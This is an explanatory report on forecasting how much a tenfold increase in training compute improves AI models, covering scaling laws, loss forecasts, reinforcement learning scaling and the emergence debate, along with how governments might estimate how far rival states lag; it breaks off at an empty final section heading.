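# Predicting the gain from a tenfold increase in AI training compute, and judging how far rivals lag

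## The two quantities and why they are uncertain

Companies train the most capable AI models by using computers to adjust billions of numbers inside them, called parameters, until the models' output fits a very large body of text and other data. For over a decade, developers have improved models largely by using more computing power, or compute, to train them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, credits larger scale with about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the ten years to 2024. It found that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes 17 to 20 months.

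A government that follows AI development wants to know how much better the next model will be if its developer trains it with ten times the compute of the last one, and how far behind or ahead a rival state is. Even developers cannot say precisely how good their next model will be. In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, could name the Texas site where the company was training its next model, but expected only that it would be the best in the world, "hopefully by a lot", according to a transcript on the web page *GPT 6*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that how models acquire new capabilities is often difficult to predict, even for the companies that train them.

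### What security leaders need to know

For OpenAI's *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen people who have had to make such judgements, including a former US national security adviser, a former secretary of the Navy and the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory. None expressed confidence that they could predict the future of AI or that they knew the best course of action. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

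Pruet and colleagues separate forecasting the growth of computing from forecasting its effects. Technology and economics limit how fast computing can grow, so analysts can at least approximate it. How much computing and research a model needs to reach an important threshold of ability remains an open question in their account. They describe two limiting cases, one in which ability improves gradually as resources increase, and one in which it improves so abruptly that a small lead brings a decisive advantage. "Spiky" AI, with extraordinary ability in a few narrow areas such as cyber-security, falls between the two.

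Their example of an abrupt change concerns military planning. A move might look attractive but turn out badly after eight further decisions. A planning system that looks seven decisions ahead would fall into this trap, while one that looks eight ahead would avoid it. Steady growth in planning depth therefore brings no benefit against the trap until the step from seven to eight, which brings all of it. They expect real operations to contain many such traps, but they give no measurements of any actual system.

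Their narrowest question about rivals, which they leave open, is whether a nation with ten times the AI computing of an adversary could make scientific discoveries decisively faster. They observe that only a few countries produce frontier models and that many groups are not far behind, but they don't estimate the distance. They are more concerned that outsiders can see so little. A small data centre might produce a militarily important discovery without a test range or factory that would reveal it. They propose that analysts track how much model output a country can sustain at a given quality, and how quickly it could redirect its computing in an emergency. Both measures would be useful, but they cover only resources, so a government couldn't learn from them how capable a rival's best model is.

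*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), an earlier paper from Los Alamos, argues that this kind of ignorance is fairly new. For decades, American scientists could use their own work to judge what other countries might achieve, because everyone drew on the same science and faced the same human limits. But no theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer might find. A rival would also keep any breakthrough secret, so the lack of an announcement should not reassure anyone. The paper's best example of failed extrapolation is protein folding. In a regular competition, accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. An analyst who extended that line would have expected the accuracy of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system, in the 2070s, but AlphaFold reached it within a few years.

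Hickey (2024) writes in *The GPT Dilemma* that general improvement in new models can be anticipated, but advances in a particular domain are difficult to predict. States also test military uses covertly, and those domains matter most to a rival. Hickey, like Pruet's co-authors, worked at OpenAI, so these papers are not fully independent sources.

Pruet and colleagues doubt that better dates would change much, because two years and ten years are both short compared with the time that security institutions need to change. Their argument is persuasive for a submarine programme, but less so for a state wondering whether its rival is about to pull ahead. They also note that a state has less reason to attack early if it believes it has time to respond.

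### Counting compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. For an ordinary language model a short formula comes close:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to calculate how to change the parameter. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That implies about 300 billion tokens, since 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion is 3.15 × 10²³. For GPT-4, released three years later, Epoch AI estimates 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 70 times as much. The largest training run on its public list, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

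Training begins with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts questions or tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. These attempts use compute too, because the model has to write an answer before it can be graded. A finished model also uses compute while answering. Since late 2024 developers have sold "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before they reply. Given more compute for this, such a model completes many tasks that it would otherwise fail. The ability of a single trained model therefore depends partly on how much compute its user is willing to pay for.

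"Ten times more compute" is ambiguous because it can refer to the whole training run or only to the training that follows pretraining. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives an illustrative model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. Ten times more of the later training would cost $20 million and raise the total cost by only 9%, while a tenfold larger run would cost about $2 billion. The smaller increase may still be the better purchase, since Epoch estimates that new reasoning methods gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. It concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. The exact figures are uncertain, but the case suggests that the size of a training run is not enough to judge a model's ability.

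The phrase can also refer to everything a company spends on research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. For two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. OpenAI's total was about $5 billion. If it had spent ten times as much on final runs and the same on everything else, the total would have nearly doubled. These are shares of spending, and the shares of computing operations may differ because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. A company's full compute bill also includes serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50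 billion, roughly triple the year before.

Regulators have had to choose a definition of training compute. Under the guidelines reproduced in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025), the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so a developer who counts only pretraining will report a smaller number for the same model. Epoch AI raises a harder case, in which a large model writes the training data for a small one and it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one.

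Better methods complicate the count further, because they let developers reach the same result with fewer operations. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained since some reference date. If methods have become three times as efficient, a run with ten times the operations has thirty times the effective compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) starts from spending instead of operations, so it also multiplies by gains in hardware, since a dollar buys more operations each year. A count in FLOP already includes those gains, so multiplying by them would count them twice.

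### The jump and the two gaps

A capability jump is the difference in measured ability between a new model and the best one before it, and its size depends on the measure. A model that improves from 90% to 95% on a test has gained five points and halved its failures. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks, so the relevant measure is the success rate, which cannot exceed 100%. The other wants the agent to complete longer tasks at a tolerable error rate, and task length has no upper limit.

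The choice also affects the comparison between rivals. The authors compare a developer whose spending grows exponentially with one on a fixed budget, assuming that both benefit equally from better methods and hardware. They prove that the poorer developer eventually catches up on any measure with a ceiling. Without a ceiling, the gap can last forever, and it keeps growing if the score rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. The proof concerns the very long run and doesn't say when the poorer developer would catch up, but it implies that a reported narrowing of the gap may be partly due to the test used.

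Analysts usually express the distance between rivals as time, and there are two ways to do it. One is the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. For example, the leader might score 100 points on a measure of ability at month 0, 112 at month 12 and 130 at month 24. If the follower scores 112 at month 24, the backward-looking gap is twelve months, because the leader reached that score at month 12.

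The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current ability. On the chart, it is the horizontal distance from the leader's latest point to the follower's future curve, which is not yet known. If the follower gains 12 points a year, it will reach 130 in eighteen months; if it gains 24 points a year, it will take nine. The leader will have improved in the meantime, so the two may still not be level. The forward gap is therefore a forecast, whereas the backward gap is based on existing results. A government needs the forward gap to know how long an advantage will last.

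The two can differ a lot in practice. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3 about five months behind in July 2026 looking backward, and roughly nine to eleven months behind looking forward. The forward figure starts from the April release of Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic; counted from mid-July, the remaining wait was about five to eight months. Release dates can also hide part of the leader's progress, since Anthropic's staff had used a version of Mythos Preview since February. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese company Zhipu AI (the Z.ai mentioned above), warned in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the gap may be widening because American companies hold many models they have not released.

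### From a compute shortfall to a lag

Suppose a government knows that a rival has one tenth of its compute. If the leader's compute grows by a factor *g* each year, a rival with 1/*R* of that compute is log *R* / log *g* years behind. With *R* = 10 and *g* between 4 and 5, that is the 17 to 20 months given earlier. This lag in compute is also the lag in ability only if the follower uses its compute as well as the leader did at the same scale. Followers have some help, so they may use it better.

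Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines what helps companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute keep up. They can invent better methods or copy them, but the leaders can do both too, and can run more experiments. Training on the outputs of a stronger model, known as distillation, favours the follower more clearly. Epoch tentatively guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it. If "several" means three to five, the remaining shortfall amounts to about five to ten months of growth. Epoch has measured an average lag of seven months for Chinese models, which falls within that range. The agreement is weak evidence, because the saving from distillation is a guess.

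National totals can also mislead, because a model comes from one project rather than a whole country. *Why America wins*, AI Futures Project's commentary on its own scenario, gives the United States five times as many advanced chips as China but puts China only three to six months behind. It assumes that China gathers chips worth 10% of the world's compute into one national project, while the leading American company holds 15 to 20%. The ratio between the two projects is therefore 1.5 to 2, rather than five. If compute grows fourfold to fivefold a year, that ratio amounts to a lag of about three to six months, which matches the scenario. If China did not concentrate its chips, the ratio would be higher, even if neither country's chip total changed.

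Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Converting that ratio into months of lag requires knowing what else each side runs and how well it uses its chips.

The conversion also depends on how much the next training run will gain from more compute. If ability improves gradually with compute, a rival with half the leader's compute has a slightly weaker model, and a lag of a few months is a fair description of its position. If ability improves abruptly, the same rival may completely lack an important capability until its own compute reaches the level that capability requires.

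## What controlled training runs predict well

Loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, even where abilities may appear abruptly. Loss is the average error of a model's predictions on text it has not seen. Developers forecast it by training a series of small models, called a ladder, with the same design, the same mixture of text, and fixed rules for adjusting the other settings as the models grow. They then fit a curve to the final losses and extend it to the compute of the run they are planning.

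Developers must divide each compute budget between a larger model and more text. A model that is too small cannot make full use of the text, and one that is too large leaves too little compute to train it on enough text. They therefore train models of several sizes at the same budget, find the lowest loss, and repeat this at higher budgets. When they forecast the large run, they assume that it will also use the best division.

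Researchers usually measure loss in nats per token. A model with a loss of *L* gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of e^−*L*, so a loss of 2 nats means about 13.5%. Loss depends on the test text and how the developer splits it into tokens, so losses from different projects are not directly comparable.

### A tenfold step under two laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. For well-allocated compute *C*, they found a power law:

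*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.050

Here *C*₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11% from any starting point. With this constant, a run of 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP has a loss of 2.66 nats. A tenfold increase in compute lowers it to 2.37, and another lowers it to 2.11.

The formula sets no lower limit on loss, but real loss cannot fall to zero because nobody can predict every next word in a text. Kaplan and colleagues recognized that their trend had to level off. Their laws for compute and for data contradicted each other at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP and a loss of 1.7 nats, though they warned that this point was uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with more than twenty times that much compute.

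At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and included a floor in their formula:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss of an ideal predictor, which no amount of training can remove. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training. The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

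To test their results, they trained a model named Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

They recommend increasing model size and text in equal proportion, so a tenfold step multiplies each by the square root of ten, about 3.2. The loss becomes

1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 = 1.86

The reducible part of the loss, everything above the floor, falls by about 30%, but the total loss falls by less than 4%. The average probability the model assigns to the correct token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%.

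*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the published constants fitted the data poorly. The team recovered 240 data points from a chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and refitted the formula, which raised the estimated floor to 1.82. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding in the published constants had added to the error. With the new constants, the same tenfold step lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.92. This cuts the reducible part, meaning the loss above the floor, by a third, but that part is smaller to begin with than under the published constants.

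| Formula | Floor (nats) | Loss before and after a tenfold step | Fall in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, from 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | none | 2.66 → 2.37 | 11% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, from Chinchilla's scale | 1.69 | 1.94 → 1.86 | 3.7% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, from Chinchilla's scale | 1.82 | 1.97 → 1.92 | 2.7% |

A 3% fall in loss may still matter a lot. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance between loss and its floor is the more meaningful measure, and that even a small reduction in that distance might improve quality significantly. Predicting the gain in test scores is a separate problem. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmark accuracy varies less predictably with scale than loss does.

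### Why the two laws differ

Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 applies to the whole loss, while Chinchilla's larger exponents apply only to the part above the floor. Nearly every study that leaves out the floor gets an exponent of about 0.05, according to the survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) plots both formulas and finds similar slopes between roughly 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP, but strong divergence outside that range. Small runs are therefore little help in choosing between the formulas, and recent frontier runs, at 10²⁵ FLOP and above, are far outside the range where the two agree.

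The teams also gave different advice on how to use a tenfold increase. Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more text. Part of the difference came from the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for all models, so the losses they measured partway through a run were higher than if the run had been planned to end there. That made training on less text look worse than it was. They also relied on smaller models and did not count the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a very small model. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) starts from Chinchilla's formula, uses smaller models, leaves out the vocabulary parameters, and gets an exponent for model size close to Kaplan's.

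The correction had a large practical effect. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, but was a quarter of the size and trained on over four times as much text. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Developers who followed the older advice wasted compute even though their results fit a smooth curve, so a good fit does not show that a developer is using compute well.

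Later work kept the advice to scale model size and training data equally but made it less precise. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported the exponent for model size in their formula to within 0.001. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes a separate recovery of the data from Hoffmann and colleagues' charts. That data gave an interval centred on 0.50 and more than forty times as wide as the original.

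### How far forecasts of loss have held

OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It did this by fitting a curve that levels off at a minimum loss. Outsiders could not verify the prediction. Publishing the forecast before the run ends is a stronger test.

Marin, an open research project, trained a series of increasingly large models called Delphi, in work led by Will Held. The model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* describes models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. The largest has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. The team predicted its final loss to within 0.2% from runs that used 300 times less compute. At a loss of about 2 nats, that is an error of at most about 0.004 nats, far smaller than the 0.05 to 0.07 nats by which a tenfold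 increase in compute lowers loss at Chinchilla's scale.

Marin also registered a forecast for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The model had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time. Marin forecast a loss of 2.252 (Liang 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The finished run reached a lower loss, so the forecast was too pessimistic.

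Other tests have gone less well. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted the formula to the Chinchilla data. It described the runs well when they fitted it to all of them, but its predictions got worse when they withheld the largest runs, which used up to 50 times the compute of the rest. Their alternative simulates a simplified training process and includes the batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments. It predicted loss better at up to 1,000 times the fitted compute, but their largest run used only about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute.

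Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, raise a more basic difficulty. A ladder may contain only a few dozen models, and many different curves can fit them about equally well. The researchers fitted Chinchilla's formula to four published ladders, including Delphi, by the standard method, then searched for other curves that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Some of that spread arose because the standard method failed to find the best fit. But on artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

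These results are compatible with Delphi's success. Marin chose one curve in advance and it predicted correctly, which rules out hindsight but doesn't show that another curve that fit equally well would have done the same. Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for the most extreme predictions consistent with the data, so their range doesn't show which outcomes are likely. The range would presumably be much narrower for a tenfold increase than for a 300-fold one.

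Much of the contrast comes from whether error is measured in loss or in compute. Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that a small error in loss corresponds to a large error in compute. With Chinchilla's published constants, a 1% error in loss at its scale is equivalent to a factor of 1.7 in compute. A developer checking whether the next run will go to plan can tolerate that, but it matters more to an analyst converting a difference between two rivals into months. If compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a factor of 14 in compute represents 20 to 23 months of growth.

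### Recipes that change the exponent

Better methods usually save a fixed proportion of compute. If a new method saves 30% on a small run, it saves about 30% on a large one, and the scaling curve moves without changing its slope. A single multiplier can therefore convert training compute into effective compute at every scale.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found changes to a model's design that also make the curve steeper. The most effective was to begin training with fewer layers and add copies of the middle ones partway through. They tuned each design separately and compared it with a standard model trained on the same text. The standard model needed 1.6 times as much compute to match the loss of the most effective design at 10²⁰ FLOP, and 1.8 times as much at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. They project a factor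 of 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

Only the first figure lies within the range of their ladder. They checked the new design's curve with one run at eight times the largest compute used in the fit, and the loss was 0.03 nats below the forecast. The lower loss is good for the design, but the forecast error is larger than Delphi's, even though the extrapolation was much shorter. The projection to 10²⁵ FLOP extends to 8,000 times the compute of that run.

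Even if the projection holds, it only modestly changes the gain from a single tenfold step. Between 1.2 × 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, the new design's advantage grows by half over almost four tenfold steps, or about 11% per step. Ten times more compute with the new design is therefore equivalent to about eleven times more with the old one. The gain accumulates over several steps, though. If two rivals adopt the same design, the one with more compute gets the larger multiplier, so an analyst who applies one efficiency factor to both will underestimate the gap between them.

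Tuning also affects the result. When the team gave one of the altered designs the standard model's settings, the improvement in its exponent disappeared. A laboratory testing on a small budget could easily discard a promising idea without having tuned the settings to suit it.

### Reinforcement learning

None of these laws covers reinforcement learning, where developers usually track a model's pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so the natural curve is S-shaped. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used this form:

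*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the pass rate before this training starts and *A* is the ceiling. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

The gain from a tenfold increase in compute depends on where on the curve it starts. Suppose a model starts with a pass rate of 20%, its ceiling is 60% and *B* is 1. With a tenth of *C*mid, its pass rate is 24%. Ten times more compute raises that to 40%, the next tenfold increase raises it to 56%, and the one after that adds only about three points. Results near the bottom of such a curve are a poor guide to its ceiling, because curves with very different ceilings can start out almost identical.

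The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Most changes to the method altered how quickly the model approached its ceiling, but some altered the ceiling itself. Calculating the model's final outputs with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 on held-out mathematics problems. In the longest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the result at 100,000. That is a twofold extrapolation within one run, whereas Delphi's was 300-fold and across models, so the evidence that developers can forecast reinforcement learning is much weaker.

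Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, doubts that reinforcement learning scales well. Ord's essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) starts from charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They plot accuracy on a mathematics competition against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute the model uses to think before it answers. Ord infers that raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times more thinking, or about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord combines this with estimates that 1,000 times more thinking improves performance about as much as 100 times more pretraining. On these figures, matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

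Developers could afford steep increases in reinforcement learning compute at first because they began with so little. In Epoch AI's example, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total training cost. By mid-2025, xAI was reporting that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From that starting point, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord adds that much of the measured gain comes from the model thinking longer, which users pay for with every answer.

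Critics replied that the extra thinking need not be permanent. A developer can let a model think at length, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model to produce them more directly. They also objected that public comparisons can't separate the causes, because a new release may differ in its base model, its later training and how much thinking it is allowed. A single generation of models is therefore a weak basis for a general law.

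Ord's point about cost is stronger than the estimate of the slope, because it depends only on reinforcement learning no longer being a small part of the budget. The slope comes from one early model on one test, and Khatri and colleagues showed that better methods can change both how fast performance improves and where it levels off. Reasoning models have improved greatly since 2025, but developers have kept changing everything at once, so these gains don't show whether the slope estimate is right.

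### When the forecasts apply

A forecast of loss is reliable only while the large run follows the same recipe as the small ones, including the ratio of text to model size. Many developers train smaller models on more text than the formulas recommend, because small models are cheaper to run. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that when all the models used for the fit shared one ratio and the forecast was for other ratios, Chinchilla's formula accounted for 78% of the variation in loss on average, and Kaplan's for only 50%. The fit must also include large enough runs. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an interactive analysis of further training on Delphi models, shows that predictions get worse when readers remove the largest runs from the fit.

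The training text must also stay comparable between the small runs and the large one. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on ordinary web pages and on computer code, and the best division of compute between model size and amount of text hardly changed. But a later replication, cited by Besiroglu and colleagues, found that better text shifts the balance towards larger models. If a developer improves its text before the large run, or runs out of good text and has to use worse, the constants fitted to the small runs no longer apply.

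Having enough text is the hardest condition to meet at the frontier. Under one of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods, a run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP calls for 26.5 trillion tokens, and one about a hundred times larger calls for 292 trillion. Chen and colleagues note that compute is growing much faster than the supply of high-quality text, so developers will increasingly have to reuse text. Chinchilla's formula counts a repeated token as new and has no term for memorisation of the training text. When Chen and colleagues trained models ten times over on the same 100 million tokens, larger models eventually did worse on unseen text. Adjusting the training to discourage memorisation helped, but passing the text through the same layers several times helped more, reaching the same loss as the best adjusted standard model with 2.2 times less compute.

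## From lower loss to new abilities

A developer who forecasts the next model's loss correctly still doesn't know what that model will be able to do. Only some of the text used to measure loss is relevant to any one task. Most tests also mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for coming close. Depending on the task, the same smooth fall in loss can leave the score flat, raise it gradually or raise it suddenly.

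Marin forecast the loss of its largest Delphi model almost exactly, but the model's test scores were much harder to predict. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, every Delphi model trained with less than 10²² FLOP scored 2% or lower, while the largest, trained with 10²³ FLOP, scored 25.9%. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted an ordinary S-shaped curve to the scores of the models up to 10²² FLOP and extended it to 10²³. Its forecast for the largest model was 12 points too low, an error of almost half the true score.

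### Why equal gains look unequal

Forecasters often describe success in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The log-odds are 0 at a success rate of 50% and about −3.9 at 2%. If each tenfold increase in compute adds one unit to the log-odds, a model that succeeds 2% of the time rises to 5%, a gain of 3 points, while a model that succeeds 50% of the time rises to 73%, a gain of 23 points. The gains shrink again near 100%, so a model at 95% rises only to 98%.

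A forecaster who plotted log-odds here would see a straight line and could extend it, but only with good measurements of the low scores. On a test of 100 questions, the difference between 2% and 5% is three right answers, which could easily be luck. A model that gets every question wrong can't be plotted at all, because its log-odds are minus infinity. The constant gain per tenfold step is also an assumption, and it may not hold for real tasks.

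Long tasks exaggerate the effect. Suppose a task has 20 steps, one failure ruins it, and each step succeeds or fails independently. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task's success rate triples to 36%.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | almost never |
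| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

As reliability per step rises from 80% to 95%, success on the five-step task improves gradually, the 20-step task goes from almost hopeless to fairly likely, and the 100-step task still looks impossible. The steps in real tasks are not independent. A model does better than the figures in the table if it notices and repairs its mistakes, but it fails if it cannot do one essential step, however reliable it is at the rest.

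On multiple-choice tests, a model's answer is usually the option to which it gives the highest probability, so its score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. If training raises the probability of the right answer from 30% to 40% but raises that of one wrong answer from 25% to 45%, the model now gets the question wrong. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this movement of probability among wrong options as the reason multiple-choice scores are so hard to predict.

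### The dispute over emergence

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) described abilities that appear suddenly as emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them, larger models have them, and nobody could have predicted them by extending the smaller models' scores. On short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did far better.

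Their most instructive case is Word in Context, a test of word meaning. GPT-3 failed it, and its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be at fault. Google's PaLM had the same general design. A version trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP also failed, but one trained with roughly eight times as much compute scored above chance, so beating chance did not require a new design.

Wei and colleagues noted that better training text might lower these thresholds. A rival with less compute could therefore gain an ability that the leader's early models lacked. They also checked six of the tasks with a measure based on loss and found that small models were improving even while their scores stayed flat. They concluded that strict scoring could hide gradual progress but was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, because several occurred on classification tasks, which don't require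 long answers that could be partly wrong.

Wide spacing between the models also made the rises look sharper. By their count, three-digit addition emerged in GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter model and longer addition in the 175-billion-parameter model, which used 13 times as much compute. A steep but smooth rise between two models that far apart looks the same as a true jump.

In 2023 three researchers at Stanford turned the scoring problem into a general explanation. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers had created the jumps by their choice of measure. If an answer has *L* tokens and all must be correct, then

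accuracy ≈ *p*^*L* = e^(−*L* × loss)

where *p* is the probability of getting one token right and the loss refers to the tokens of the answer. Take an answer of five tokens and let the loss halve twice, from 1 nat to 0.5 to 0.25. Accuracy goes from 0.7% to 8% to 29%, which on a chart looks like an ability appearing. The expected number of wrong tokens goes from 3.2 to 2.0 to 1.1, falling by roughly one each time.

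"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. The researchers first looked at GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict score but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that produced many of the reported jumps. More than 92% of the abilities that an earlier analysis had labelled emergent appeared under just two measures, one requiring an exact match and the other requiring the right option to have the highest probability. On tasks where LaMDA had shown jumps, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities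 are from the truth. The researchers also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

This is convincing for arithmetic, where the formula predicted the shape of the curves. But the team picked the smoother measures after the jumps had been reported, and a forecaster would need to pick the right measure beforehand. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence, and later experiments support their view.

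In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam, during training. They measured accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. All three began to improve only after loss fell below a certain value, so replacing accuracy with a continuous score did not remove the threshold.

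In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models to add and tested them on longer sums. They repeated the training with different random seeds, which set a model's starting point and the order of its data. The results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading around an average, even when the team scored the models by the loss on their worst token, a continuous measure. For such an ability, a forecast of the average result would match almost no actual model, and a developer that can afford only one large run gets a single result drawn at random from the distribution.

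The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) accepts that the choice of measure explains some reported cases but not all. Researchers have since seen sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal workings during a single training run. The 2022 list therefore included many gradual improvements that coarse tests made look sudden, but the 2023 explanation applies to fewer cases than its title suggests.

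Neither side disputes that a score can go from almost nothing to a useful level within one tenfold increase in compute, and for a government this matters more than what they disagree about. If a new model can break into a computer system that the previous one could not, it makes little difference to the victim that the probability of each correct token had been rising smoothly for years. That smooth rise helps only if someone was measuring it and knew how to convert it into a success rate.

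### Forecasting scores from smaller runs

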